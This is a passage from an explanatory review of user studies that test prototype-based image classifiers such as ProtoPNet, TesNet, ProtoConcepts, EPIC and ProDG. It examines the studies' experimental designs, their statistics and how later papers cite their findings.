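They trained the networks on CUB, on Stanford Cars (photographs of 196 car models), and on seven ImageNet classes of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. All six used the same underlying image network, and the researchers aimed to train them until they classified at least 70% of the test images correctly, or 90% for the ImageNet classes. But ProtoPool reached only 49.53% on the cars, so some of its poor results may reflect a badly trained model. The researchers used the first photograph in each bird and car folder and the first 15 in each ImageNet class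 as query images, so they could not pick flattering examples.

### Choosing instead of rating

There are two reasons to prefer choices to ratings when a question is as vague as whether a prototype "makes sense". First, a rating may depend on the worker's generosity and on chance, as well as on how good most people would find the prototype. Suppose a generous worker gives every decent prototype a 4 and a strict one gives it a 3. If the generous worker happens to see more of TesNet's prototypes and the strict one more of SPARROW's, TesNet will get the higher average even if the two methods are equally good. When one worker sees both prototypes and picks the better one, that worker's generosity affects both equally. Second, seeing two pictures gives the worker something to compare each one with.

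In the prototype experiment, workers saw two training images, each with a region marked by a different method. The instructions defined a good patch as one that contains identifying parts of the subject and nothing else, and asked workers to imagine someone pointing at the region and saying that this is a bird, or a car, because of this part. In the similarity experiment, workers saw two pairs of images, each showing a prototype and the region it had matched in a query image, and chose the pair whose regions were conceptually closer. The researchers used only the prototypes that had mattered most for the classification.

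A forced choice can't show whether either option is good, and a method's win rate depends on which methods it is compared with. TesNet's prototypes won 73.26% of their comparisons, but that is an average over six opponents, and adding a weak eighth method would have raised it. Davoodi and colleagues therefore repeated both experiments with new images and two more options, "Both" and "None". They kept the two-picture layout to check whether the ranking of the methods stayed the same, since a drastic change would have pointed to a hidden problem in the study design.

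They call these the absolute experiments, and a method's score is the share of comparisons in which workers chose it, either alone or as part of "Both". The extra options bring back one of the problems with ratings, because workers have to decide how good is good enough. The instructions also still asked for the better of the two, so a worker who found both patches good, but one of them better, could reasonably choose that one or "Both". The score therefore mixes acceptance and preference. Its chance level is 50%, because two of the four options count as choosing a given method.

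| Method | Prototype preferred | Prototype acceptable | Match preferred | Match acceptable | Decision predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 73.26% | 95.18% | 71.88% | 42.98% | 92.86% |
| ProtoTree | 63.64% | 89.56% | 51.93% | 34.97% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 51.65% | 65.50% | 64.47% | 40.41% | 96.01% |
| ProtoPool | 47.41% | 61.11% | 48.25% | 31.71% | 48.77% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04% | 60.26% | 46.12% | 35.03% | 89.92% |
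| ACE | 37.64% | 53.25% | 22.63% | 30.56% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 38.69% | 51.79% | 43.89% | 36.74% | 85.40% |

"Preferred" refers to the forced choices and "acceptable" to the versions with "Both" and "None".

### Most prototypes made sense to the workers

Workers accepted 51.79% of SPARROW's prototypes, the lowest share, and 95.18% of TesNet's, the highest. The forced choices support this result because the winners of all 21 possible pairings fit a single order. From most to least preferred, it is TesNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, ACE, Deformable ProtoPNet, SPARROW. If every pairing had been decided by a coin toss, such a consistent order would come up about once in 400 attempts. Nobody can say what the right answer is, but the workers seem to have applied a common standard.

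Davoodi and colleagues also report results for each pairing, which let us reconstruct the counts behind the percentages. TesNet's 95.18% is 336 of 353 comparisons, and SPARROW's 51.79% is 217 of 419. In the 50 comparisons between TesNet and ProtoTree, workers accepted TesNet's prototype 49 times and ProtoTree's 46 times, so they must have answered "Both" at least 45 times. ProtoTree lost most of its forced choices against TesNet even though workers found nearly all of its prototypes acceptable, and the extra options were meant to reveal such cases.

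The scores in the middle of the table are less stable than their two decimal places imply. Workers accepted Deformable ProtoPNet's prototypes in 65 of 87 comparisons with SPARROW, but in only 20 of 54 with ACE. SPARROW and ACE scored almost the same overall, so a weaker opponent can't explain the difference. Perhaps the two pairings happened to use different prototypes or a different mix of birds, cars and animals. TesNet did well against every opponent, with workers accepting its prototypes in 89.83% to 98.18% of comparisons.

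Davoodi and colleagues suggest reasons for several of these results. ProtoTree has to classify an image with a few decisions, so each of its prototypes needs to distinguish between classes. ProtoPool's shared prototypes tend to be too broad, while those of Deformable ProtoPNet cover such small patches that they show very little. One of SPARROW's training terms pulls prototypes towards patches that are common in the training images, and these patches are often background. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. Training SPARROW without that term, for example, would test the last one.

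### Fewer than half of the matches looked alike

In the similarity experiment, TesNet again came first, with 42.98%, and ProtoPNet second, with 40.41%. The difference is smaller than its standard error of about three points, so the two are tied. No method reached 50%. Based on the reconstructed counts, workers answered "None" in at least 28% of the 1,984 comparisons. In the prototype experiment, they answered "Both" in at least 36% of the 1,304 comparisons.

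TesNet thus has prototypes that nearly everyone accepts and matches that most people reject. This can happen because training rewards the classifier for placing the query image closer to the prototypes of the right class than to those of other classes, whether or not the match looks convincing. If the nearest region in a photograph of a fox lies at a squared distance of 6 from the fox prototype and 9 from the wolf prototype, ProtoPNet's formula gives scores of about 0.15 and 0.11. Neither prototype is a good match, but the fox prototype scores higher, so the classification is correct. The explanation would then show a clear picture of a fox's ear next to a part of the query image that looks nothing like it.

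While preparing the experiments, Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet still classified about 88% of images correctly with only one prototype for each of the seven ImageNet classes, although the prototypes bore very little resemblance to the regions they matched. A photograph of a fox can be classified correctly without closely resembling the fox prototype, as long as it is closer to that prototype than to the other six.

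Choosing the number of prototypes therefore involves a trade-off. A person could keep seven prototypes in mind and understand the model in general, but the matches would be poor. A set of 1,000 is more likely to include a prototype that really resembles the query image, but nobody can survey them all. Adding prototypes also helps less and less, because many are near-duplicates. The researchers suggest counting the unique prototypes while testing a model on people, and looking for a compromise.

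#### The two similarity experiments disagree

According to Davoodi and colleagues, the ranking of the methods stayed mostly the same when they added "Both" and "None". This is true of the prototype experiment. In the similarity experiment, TesNet and ProtoPNet stayed at the top and ACE at the bottom, but SPARROW rose from sixth to third and ProtoTree fell from third to fifth. The individual pairings differ much more:

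| Pairing | Match preferred, forced choice | Match acceptable, with "Both" and "None" |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet and ACE | 87.30% and 12.70% | 31.18% and 29.03% |
| TesNet and ACE | 87.00% and 13.00% | 35.80% and 25.93% |
| TesNet and SPARROW | 80.23% and 19.77% | 31.31% and 35.35% |
| TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet | 75.21% and 24.79% | 46.46% and 52.53% |

Adding "None" should lower both shares, but it should not eliminate a preference of 87 to 13. "Both" counts equally for each method, so the shares differ only when workers single out one match more often than the other. In 93 comparisons between ProtoPNet and ACE, they singled out ProtoPNet's match only two more times than ACE's. TesNet's large leads over SPARROW and Deformable ProtoPNet became small deficits.

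The new images may be responsible, or workers may have used "None" to get through difficult comparisons quickly. Random clicking can't explain the low scores, because it would have pulled them towards 50%. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that people often fail to see the similarity the model has found. The evidence is much weaker for the exact percentages and for the differences between methods in the "acceptable" column.

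### Predicting what the model decided

In the third experiment, workers had to predict which class the model had chosen for a query image. They saw the image with the ten prototypes that matched it best, ordered from best to worst. The task covered only five of the seven methods, because ACE makes no decisions and ProtoTree's chain of yes-or-no steps did not fit the format.

Every prototype was shown with its class number and a relative confidence. The best match always had 100%, and the others were scaled to it. In the earlier worked example, scores of 2.40 and 0.69 would become 100% and 29%. These percentages are easier to read than the raw scores, but they hide how good the best match is, since even a weak match gets 100% if the rest are weaker.

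Ten prototypes are a faithful summary only if they lead to the same decision as the full set. To check this, Davoodi and colleagues had the model classify each image again using only the ten strongest prototypes. They kept the image only if the decision stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. On CUB, most of ProtoPNet's and Deformable ProtoPNet's decisions stayed the same, but only 12% of ProtoPool's did. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool reached its original decision in 39% of cases.

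For the images that passed, workers correctly predicted 96.01% of ProtoPNet's decisions and 48.77% of ProtoPool's. The other three methods scored between 85% and 93%. The workers judged 607 explanations, about 120 per method on average, which is enough to distinguish ProtoPool from the other methods but not ProtoPNet from TesNet.

The filter makes sense for testing whether people can follow an explanation, because nobody can predict a decision from evidence that points to a different one. But it also removes the cases in which the ten prototypes on the screen would mislead a user. ProtoPool's result looks far worse with those cases included. If its 48.77% also holds for birds, workers could predict about half of the 12% of decisions that passed the filter, or roughly 6% of all decisions, plus some of the rest by luck.

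The display may explain part of ProtoPool's difficulty. The model's 200 bird species share 202 prototypes, and each species uses up to ten, so an average prototype can count towards nearly ten species. The screen listed only the top three, so even workers who added up the evidence correctly would have missed many of the links the model used.

Workers were told in the instructions that the model's prediction depends on how similar and how frequent the prototypes of a class are, and they could see the class numbers and confidences on the screen. They could therefore find the answer by counting numbers, without looking at a bird. This is one reason why the 96% score can't be compared directly with the much lower scores in other studies.

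### The dispute with HIVE

Davoodi and colleagues say their design fixes flaws in HIVE. Their complaint about HIVE's size is fair, but their other objections vary in how well they fit what HIVE did.

They object that HIVE relied on fine-grained ratings, whose options mean different things to different people. HIVE's ratings of similarity and of confidence in a prediction used only four points, and the supplementary material for "HIVE" gives each point a verbal label, such as "somewhat similar". For the agreement task, Kim and colleagues then reduced the four points to two, belief or disbelief. Their main measure, the distinction task, was a choice among options and had a right answer. The objection therefore applies mainly to the similarity ratings, and the options "Both" and "None" pose a similar problem because workers must still decide where to set the threshold.

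The complaint that HIVE hid the scores is accurate. HIVE removed them because seeing a score would have influenced people's similarity ratings, so one screen could not both show the scores and collect unbiased ratings. Davoodi and colleagues solved this problem by running separate experiments.

They add that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class, which they call the opposite of how many of these models work. This is wrong for ProtoPNet. Chen and colleagues describe a model in which each class has its own ten prototypes and the evidence for a class comes mainly from them. Showing the prototypes of four candidate classes in four groups reflects that calculation quite well. The criticism would apply to ProtoPool, whose classes share prototypes, but HIVE did not test ProtoPool.

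Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE used class labels to measure the quality of prototypes, although nothing suggested that participants knew 200 species of birds. Participants did not need to know them, because HIVE hid the names to prevent anyone from relying on prior knowledge and used the true class only to mark the answers. Davoodi and colleagues took the same precaution when they replaced class names with numbers. A more charitable version of the objection is that untrained participants may miss the difference between two sparrows even when the prototypes show it well. A low score in the distinction task could then reflect the difficulty of telling the birds apart rather than poor prototypes, and HIVE has no separate question about the prototypes to distinguish the two.

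The treatment of ProtoTree is the weakest part of the argument. Davoodi and colleagues left it out of the prediction task partly because, they say, HIVE had found that people can interpret the tree structure. HIVE found this only for a small decision tree about fruit. With ProtoTree itself, participants scored at chance in one task and only slightly above chance in the other. The 2023 study therefore ranks ProtoTree's prototypes second but reports no result for the tree structure, which participants had struggled with in HIVE.

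#### Outlines instead of rectangles

The last objection is that the rectangles ProtoPNet and ProtoTree draw around a region can include the bird even when the network responded only to the background. This objection is justified, because HIVE showed the rectangles but removed the heatmaps that could have corrected the impression that the network had responded to the bird.

Davoodi and colleagues drew an outline around the areas where the response exceeded 70%. If two patches of background on either side of a bird exceed that threshold, each gets its own outline and the bird stays outside both. Unlike a heatmap, the outline also leaves the picture underneath visible.

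An outline can still suggest more precision than the model has. ProtoPNet has only one similarity value for each cell of its 7 by 7 grid, and the software enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph. If an outline follows the curve of a beak, that shape comes from the enlargement. The values show that the network responded near the head, but not that it distinguished the beak from the feathers next to it.

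The size of the marked area may also affect people's judgements. Davoodi and colleagues suspect that Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW did worse on similarity because their patches are small. A larger patch includes more of what surrounds the part that matters, and those surroundings can make two birds' heads look alike. If so, some of the differences between methods come from how much of the image the display shows. The researchers did not test the same prototypes with both rectangles and outlines, so we don't know how much the change of display mattered.

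### Workers who agreed with the researchers

The study took precautions against careless online workers. Before the first two experiments, workers had to answer seven practice comparisons correctly. After that, two of every ten comparisons were hidden, hand-picked checks, and workers who failed them were excluded. Three people received each set of comparisons, which helped to identify anyone choosing at random.

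These checks work well when a question has a right answer. Here, workers must judge which of two patches looks more meaningful, and the answer key is based on the researchers' own judgement. A worker who agrees with them on 95% of comparisons has about a 70% chance of passing seven in a row. At 80% agreement the chance is 21%, and at 70% it is 8%. A careful worker with somewhat different taste would therefore usually fail, as would someone who clicks at random.

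How much this matters depends on the practice items. If they contrasted a bird's head with an empty patch of sky, any attentive worker would pass and the test would remove only careless ones. The one example in the similarity instructions, a face paired with paws, is similarly easy. If the items were harder to judge, the test would have selected workers who share the researchers' judgment. Davoodi and colleagues do not report how many workers failed, a number that would have helped distinguish these cases.

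The versions with "Both" and "None" are more vulnerable to this problem. They had their own practice items, and a worker who called both patches good where the researchers accepted only one would have failed. The answer key can therefore affect how strict the remaining workers are and what share of prototypes or matches they accept. With a more lenient key, workers might have accepted more than 42.98% of TesNet's matches.

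Davoodi and colleagues note that the high scores for TesNet and ProtoTree match their own observations. This match is weaker evidence than it would be from an unselected group, because every worker had first agreed with the researchers on seven comparisons. The prediction task largely avoids this problem because the model's output determines the right answer. To encourage care in that task, the researchers paid workers only if they did sufficiently better than guessing.

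### How a later paper uses the result

Researchers have since used the study to argue for prototypes in other fields. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that models for tabular data, such as credit records, should explain their decisions with prototypes. They cite the article by Davoodi and colleagues as empirical evidence that showing people prototypical parts "truly enhances interpretability".

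The article does not support the claim that prototypes enhance interpretability. Showing that would require comparing people who see prototypes with people who see something else, such as a heatmap or the bare prediction. Davoodi and colleagues compared prototype methods with one another and with ACE, whose concepts they presented in the same way. They found large differences between the methods, and workers found most matches unconvincing even for the best one. They also describe the interpretability of these networks as an assumption that needs testing.

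Later in the paper, Karolczak and Stefanowski cite the same article for a different point, that evaluations often rely on subjective satisfaction instead of task performance. This applies more to the choices between prototypes than to the prediction task, which measured performance. For the benefits of examples, they also cite a separate user study, which found that people liked explanations by example more, and understood them better, than explanations that assign importance to individual features. That comparison is more relevant to their argument, although it covered images, text and audio, not tables.

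## Choosing between two explanations: ProtoConcepts, EPIC and ProDG

When workers in the pairwise study rejected a match, they may have been looking at the wrong property. Suppose the model matches blue feathers with a curved edge to a region that is equally blue but has a straight edge. A viewer who thinks the prototype stands for a shape will find the match poor. A single pair of pictures doesn't show that the model matched them by colour.

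Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, tried to remove this ambiguity by showing several pictures for each prototype. They tested this method, ProtoConcepts, by asking people to choose between the explanations for two candidate species. Other researchers later used similar choices to test prototypes they had added to already trained classifiers. How well people do in such a test depends heavily on what the second explanation shows.

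### From one patch to many

A second picture helps viewers rule out some interpretations of a prototype. If one patch shows a grey head above a red throat and another shows a grey head above a grey throat, the prototype can't stand for red throats. Ma and colleagues describe a similar case, in which ProtoPNet's prototype for the male ruby-throated hummingbird seems to depict the red throat. The pictures from ProtoConcepts suggest something broader, which includes the grey head and its transition to the body, with either red or grey on the throat. In another example, ProtoPNet marks the area around a least tern's leg, and viewers can't tell whether the feet or the wings matter. ProtoConcepts shows several pictures of wings, so viewers can tell that the wings matter.

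This only works if the pictures differ in the right way. Patches from photographs of one species often share their colour, shape and texture, so adding more of them may rule out the background or the lighting but still not show whether the match depends on colour or shape. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that viewers still have to work out what the pictures have in common.

Showing several pictures is only faithful if the model treats them alike. ProtoPNet doesn't, because its prototype is a single vector taken from one training patch, and even a close neighbour of that patch gets a lower score. In ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the model's feature space, the abstract space in which the vectors lie. Every image region whose vector falls inside the ball gets the same score. For the version based on ProtoPNet, the score is the smaller of two values:

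score = min[ log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), log((r + 1) / (r + ε)) ]

Here d² is the squared distance from the region to the centre of the ball, and r is the radius. With r = 1 and ε = 0.0001, a region at d² = 0.1 scores 0.69 instead of the 2.40 it would get from ProtoPNet. A region at d² = 0.9 also scores 0.69, while one at d² = 10 scores 0.10, the same as in ProtoPNet. Because the model gives every training patch inside the ball the same score, they are all equally accurate pictures of the prototype.

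A ball that contains no training patches leaves nothing to show, so Ma and colleagues added a training term that pulls several prototypes of a species towards each photograph of that species. ProtoPNet pulls only the nearest one. They tested the term in a version based on ProtoPool. When it pulled one prototype per photograph, only 50 balls contained a training patch, and removing the empty balls reduced accuracy from 85.2% to 67.7%. When it pulled ten, 188 balls contained patches and accuracy stayed at about 85%.

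A second term keeps the balls small, because a large ball includes patches that have little in common. For example, one prototype in the ProtoPool version covered yellow heads and black bodies but also a bird with red and white stripes. Ma and colleagues point out that an analyst who saw this might stop trusting the prototype. An analyst shown only a single picture would have missed the problem.

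ProtoConcepts hardly changes accuracy. On CUB, ProtoPNet classified 78.0% of the images correctly without the balls and 77.9% with them. The figures were 80.1% and 80.7% with a different underlying network. The case for the method therefore depends on whether people understand its explanations better.

### Ten birds, two species each

Ma and colleagues picked ten test photographs at random and took the two species the model ranked most probable for each. Participants saw the strongest prototypes for both species, without the probabilities, and chose one species. One group of about 50 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw explanations from ProtoPNet, and another group of about 50 saw explanations from its ProtoConcepts version. The researchers discarded one response from each group because its written answers made no sense.

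The task follows HIVE's distinction task but has two candidates instead of four, so chance is 50%. In the paper's main text, participants had to say which species the model had predicted, but in the caption of the example screens, they had to pick the correct species. These answers differ only when the model is wrong, which would be about two photographs in ten at this level of accuracy.

Participants in the ProtoConcepts group, who saw several pictures per prototype, chose correctly in 62.1% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the ProtoPNet group, who saw one. That is about six right answers out of ten instead of five, and the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003). The ProtoConcepts group did significantly better than guessing (p = 0.00003), but the ProtoPNet group did not (p = 0.288).

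#### Standard deviations or standard errors

Ma and colleagues report these results as 62.1 ± 5.4 and 51.5 ± 5.2 and label the ± values as 1.96 standard deviations. The label can't be right, because it implies that the participants' scores had standard deviations of only 2.8 and 2.7 points. With ten questions, every score is a multiple of ten, so an average of 62.1% in the ProtoConcepts group requires a standard deviation of at least about 4 points, even if everyone scored either 60% or 70%.

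The values make sense if they are 1.96 standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the average, not the spread of the scores. ProtoPNet's standard error is then 2.65 points. Its average is 1.5 points, or 0.57 standard errors, above chance, which for 49 people gives the reported one-sided p-value of 0.29. The ProtoConcepts average is 4.4 standard errors above chance, which also fits. The two averages differ by 10.6 points, with a standard error of 3.8, which gives p = 0.003.

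The main result therefore holds despite the wrong label. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 to 18 points, so the benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. The interval doesn't account for how the result might change with ten different photographs. The actual standard deviation between participants was about 19 points in both groups, so roughly a third of the people who saw several pictures probably still scored 50% or less.

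#### More pictures or a different model?

The two groups saw explanations from differently trained models, as well as different numbers of pictures. In the ProtoConcepts version of ProtoPNet, the new training term acts on ten prototypes per photograph. Each species has only ten prototypes, so every photograph of a species attracts all of them. This may favour features that are visible in nearly all photographs of the species, and people might recognise such features even from a single picture.

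The candidate species could differ too, because each model supplied its own top two predictions. For the same photograph, one group may have had to choose between two sparrows and the other between a sparrow and a finch.

To isolate the effect of the number of pictures, researchers could train one ProtoConcepts model and show one group a single patch from each ball and another group several, using the same photographs and pairs of species. The single patch would be just as faithful as the full set because the model scores everything in the ball alike. Researchers could draw it at random for each participant so that an unusually helpful or unhelpful patch doesn't decide the result. A third group could see the original ProtoPNet's explanations for the same pairs of species. Comparing this group with the single-patch group would show how much the different training contributes.

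Several patches also come from several photographs, so participants learn more about what the species looks like. In HIVE, people judged heatmaps better when they had example photographs beside them. A fourth group could therefore see one patch per prototype beside other, unmarked photographs of the same species. If this group did as well as the one with several patches, the benefit to viewers would come from the extra photographs rather than the ball.

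Such an experiment would need more people than the original one. If scores vary as much as they did in 2023, about 50 participants per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10.6 points. Detecting half that difference would take about 200 per group, and the separate contributions of training and pictures to the benefit could well be that small.

### Prototypes for a classifier that already exists

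ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts require a network designed and trained to use prototypes. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2025) adds prototypes to an existing classifier without changing its predictions. The resulting post-hoc explanations look like those from a part-prototype network.

EPIC works on classifiers with a common type of final stage. The network turns an image into a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some visual feature. The classifier averages each channel over the whole image, multiplies the averages by weights and adds up the results for each class. EPIC treats each channel as a prototype and usually depicts it with the five training images that activate it most strongly, so viewers see several pictures per prototype, as they do with ProtoConcepts.

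In an ordinary network, the five images often look unrelated because one channel responds to a mixture of features. EPIC learns a matrix that recombines the channels into purer ones. A channel's purity is its value at the point where it responds most strongly, divided by the length of the vector of all channel values at that point. For example, if two channels have values of 3 and 4 at the second channel's strongest point, the second has a purity of 4/5, or 0.8, and if the values are 0 and 5, its purity is 1. EPIC also multiplies the classifier's weights by the inverse of the matrix so that the classification stays the same.

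The advantage is largest on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a standard image network, keeps its accuracy of 80.8% with EPIC but drops to 67.8% with *InfoDisent* (Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor, 2024), an earlier method that replaces and retrains the end of the network. Although EPIC leaves the predictions unchanged, its explanation is incomplete because it shows only the few channels that contributed most to the predicted class.

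#### People believed more of the wrong predictions

Borycki and colleagues ran two user studies on Clickworker, another marketplace for small online jobs. Each study had 60 participants for CUB and 60 for ImageNet. Participants were 18 to 60 years old, with an average age of 35, and received €2 for answering 20 questions within 30 minutes. Each participant saw a random selection of images.

The first study used the agreement task, and participants could be fairly or somewhat confident in either answer. Borycki and colleagues report the share of incorrect predictions that participants rejected, while the table below gives the share they believed. The table also adds d′, calculated from the group averages, which measures how well people tell correct from incorrect predictions. The InfoDisent results that Borycki and colleagues list for the same task are included.

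| Method | Images | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | CUB | 61.1% | 70.6% | −0.26 |
| EPIC | ImageNet | 63.7% | 55.3% | 0.22 |
| InfoDisent | CUB | 80.7% | 57.3% | 0.68 |
| InfoDisent | ImageNet | 60.2% | 44.7% | 0.39 |

On the bird photographs (CUB), people who saw EPIC's explanations believed 9.5 percentage points more of the wrong predictions than of the right ones. If the answers were independent, this gap would be about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Borycki and colleagues write that users had trouble identifying incorrect predictions, as they do with other methods. That understates the CUB result, because users found the explanations for wrong predictions more convincing.

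Participants' confidence in correct predictions was significantly above chance, but participants also tended to believe the model would produce the same result.

One possible cause is that EPIC's prototypes belong to channels rather than classes. A channel for yellow breasts fits a yellow-breasted bird equally well whether the classifier calls it a warbler or an oriole, and its five images may show several species. The explanation can therefore look convincing without showing what the predicted species looks like. But this can't be the only cause, because InfoDisent also ties its prototypes to channels, and its participants did much better on CUB.

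Screening participants may have made people look less trusting than they are. Borycki and colleagues excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every question. This removes people who click through without reading, but also anyone who was fairly confident in every prediction.

#### The winner against the runner-up

In the second study, participants saw an image with explanations for the two classes that the model rated highest, and had to predict which class the model had chosen. They were right 56.8% of the time on ImageNet (p = 0.0008) and 55% on CUB (p = 0.009). *InfoDisent* reports 59.3% and 64.7% for the same task on the same platform.

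Borycki and colleagues conclude that EPIC improves understanding beyond chance. The effect is real but very small. At 55% accuracy, a participant gets 11 out of 20 questions right, compared with 10 on average by guessing. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for one question in ten.

The explanations themselves may cause part of the difficulty. The same active channel can contribute to both leading classes, particularly if they are similar species. The two explanations may then share some prototypes, and only the prototypes that differ can help participants choose.

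The ± values in this study are again not comparable. Borycki and colleagues list their results beside those of earlier methods and label every ± value a standard deviation. EPIC's value on CUB, 49.7 points, is the standard deviation of single answers, each either right or wrong. The 5.4 points for ProtoConcepts are the mislabelled 1.96 standard errors from 2023. A reader who trusts the label would think that EPIC's results varied nine times as much as ProtoConcepts' did. Borycki and colleagues kept these values in the paper they published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

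### Generated pictures instead of training images

EPIC still needs training images to depict its prototypes, but these can't always be shared. A hospital, for example, may not be allowed to release the scans used to train its classifier. ProDG, a later method from several of the same researchers, uses an image generator to produce the pictures instead. It adjusts the generator's prompts for each channel until the pictures activate that channel as purely as possible. Participants have to interpret these pictures in the same way as prototypes, although they are not prototypes in the usual sense because they don't show training examples.

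*ProDG* ran its user study through an anonymous online form, without pay or a time limit. Every question came with three images from ImageNet and three from CUB. In the first part, participants rated from 1 to 5 how similar the prototype was to the query image, whether its feature was visible there, and whether the pictures for one prototype formed a coherent idea. The paper reports neither the average ratings nor the number of participants.

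Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, asked the same three questions about a related method for image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Their 26 valid responses averaged 3.15 for similarity, 3.60 for visibility and 3.56 for coherence. They report that even the similarity ratings were significantly above 3, the midpoint, which meant "partially similar" (p = 0.043). But their test statistic is 3,410.5, and the maximum for 26 people with one value each is 351. They must have pooled the individual ratings as if each came from a different person, which makes the p-value too low. As in the pairwise study, people rated the prototypes themselves higher than their resemblance to the image.

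In the second part of the ProDG study, participants also chose which of three methods explained an image best. ProDG came out slightly ahead, with a mean rank of 1.85 (lower is better), while InfoDisent had 1.95 and EPIC 2.20. If the chosen method received rank 1 and the other two received 2.5 each, participants chose ProDG about 43% of the time, InfoDisent 37% and EPIC 20%.

The paper reports that ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent, and InfoDisent from EPIC, but that ProDG does not differ significantly from EPIC. This is impossible, because the test applies one threshold to every pair, and ProDG and EPIC are the furthest apart. Lines in the diagram join methods that do not differ significantly, so someone probably misread them as marking significant differences. If so, the only significant preference is for ProDG over EPIC.

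### How the wrong option sets the difficulty

ProDG's best result comes from another choice in the second part, where participants saw two explanations for an image and picked the one that better matched it. One explanation started from the names of the classes the model had activated most strongly, and the other started from randomly selected classes. On ImageNet, participants chose the first in 73% of cases (p = 0.00003). They did worse on CUB, which the paper attributes to the similarity of the species.

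The p-value gives a rough idea of the study's size. With 73% correct, it is consistent with about 60 to 80 answers, which would mean 20 to 27 participants at three ImageNet images per person.

*ProDG* lists its 73% beside the 56.8% for EPIC and the 59.3% for InfoDisent without distinguishing between the tests. The EPIC and InfoDisent participants had to tell the model's choice from its runner-up, while the ProDG participants had to tell it from a random class. If the query image shows a snake, the runner-up is probably another snake, and its explanation will also show scales and coils. A class picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 is more likely to be something like a teapot or a bus, which participants can rule out without knowing how the model distinguishes one snake from another.

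The runner-up is difficult by definition, because it is the class with the most evidence in its favour after the winner. Signal detection theory shows how much this can matter. If impressions vary along a bell curve, as assumed for HIVE, and the participant picks the more convincing of the two explanations, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = Φ(gap / √2)

Here the gap is the difference between the two average impressions, measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose the explanation for the model's choice averages 2, the one for the runner-up 1.75 and the one for a random class 1. The same participants, seeing the same explanations for the model's choice, would then choose correctly in 57% of cases against the runner-up and in 76% against the random class.

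These invented numbers are close to the published ones. EPIC's 56.8% corresponds to a gap of 0.24 and ProDG's 73% to a gap of 0.87. How the wrong option was chosen could therefore account for the whole difference between the two methods, so the results are not evidence that generated pictures explain a decision better than training images.

The instructions also differed. EPIC's participants had to say which class the model had chosen, while ProDG's had to say which explanation matched the image better, which they could do by comparing pictures without thinking about the model. The ProDG paper is also unclear about which question produced the 73%. According to the appendix it was the fourth, but according to the heading of the results it was the fifth, in which participants chose between the three methods.

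A random alternative is still useful as a minimum test. If people can't tell the explanation for the model's choice from one for an unrelated class, the explanation is useless to them. But passing this test doesn't mean they could follow a close decision, when users are most likely to need an explanation.

Using the runner-up as the second option makes the test harder, but the difficulty varies by image and by model. If a model gives one species a probability of 51% and the next 49%, the evidence for the two is almost equal, and even a participant who reads both explanations perfectly may be unable to choose. If the probabilities are 95% and 2%, the explanations should differ clearly. Participants may therefore score higher with a model that usually gives its top class a high probability, even if its explanations are no clearer. Researchers who compare two methods could avoid this by using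 the same images and the same pairs of classes for both. They could also test each image with the runner-up, a lower-ranked class and a random class, and report how participants' accuracy changes with the difference in probability between the two options.

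## Recognising what a prototype stands for: from a guessing game to DisParQ

To choose between two explanations, people have to interpret the prototypes in them. If they can't tell what a patch of brown feathers stands for, or misread it, they can only go by their overall impression. Four studies tested whether people can tell what a prototype depicts. The first collected opinions that couldn't be scored as right or wrong, while the last used the model itself to determine the correct answer.

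### Rating how much a feature stands out

Rymarczyk and colleagues tested ProtoPool's prototypes on people in 2022. ProtoPool subtracts a prototype's average similarity over the whole image from its highest similarity, to penalise prototypes that resemble every part of an image about equally. The researchers expected this "focal similarity" to produce prototypes that stand out.

Forty Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw training photographs, each next to a copy with a heatmap of the prototype's response. For each one, they answered the question "How salient is the feature pointed out by the AI system?" on a scale from 1 ("least salient") to 5 ("most salient"). Each worker rated 60 images, ten for each of three models on both CUB and Stanford Cars, without knowing which model an image came from. The models were ProtoPool, ProtoTree and a version of ProtoPool that used ProtoPNet's similarity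 formula instead of focal similarity.

The average ratings were 3.66 for ProtoPool, 2.87 for ProtoTree and 2.85 for the reduced ProtoPool. The published counts of each answer also give the results by dataset:

| Model | Average, birds | Average, cars | Rated 4 or 5, birds | Rated 4 or 5, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool | 3.86 | 3.47 | 66% | 48% |
| ProtoTree | 2.50 | 3.23 | 27% | 43% |
| ProtoPool without focal similarity | 2.86 | 2.85 | 38% | 33% |

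ProtoPool's lead over ProtoTree comes almost entirely from the birds, since on cars it is only about a quarter of a point. The two versions of ProtoPool give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in focal similarity, which raised the average by one point on birds and 0.6 points on cars. Focal similarity hardly changed the model's accuracy (85.5% with it and 85.3% without on CUB), so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

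Rymarczyk and colleagues give ProtoPool's average as 3.66 ± 2.00 and call this a confidence interval, but 2.00 is about two standard deviations of the individual answers. A confidence interval for the average of 800 answers would be much narrower.

The bigger problem is the word "salient", which many people would take to mean conspicuous. Focal similarity favours prototypes that respond to a small area, so its heatmaps tend to show one compact bright spot. A worker may find the spot salient without knowing whether it stands for the wing's colour, its stripes or its edge. In the pairwise study, workers judged whether a marked patch contained an identifying part of the subject, and they preferred ProtoTree's prototypes to ProtoPool's. That study used separately trained models, so the two results don't contradict each other, but how the methods rank may well depend on which quality people are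 asked to judge.

### Sorting a mixed prototype into A and B

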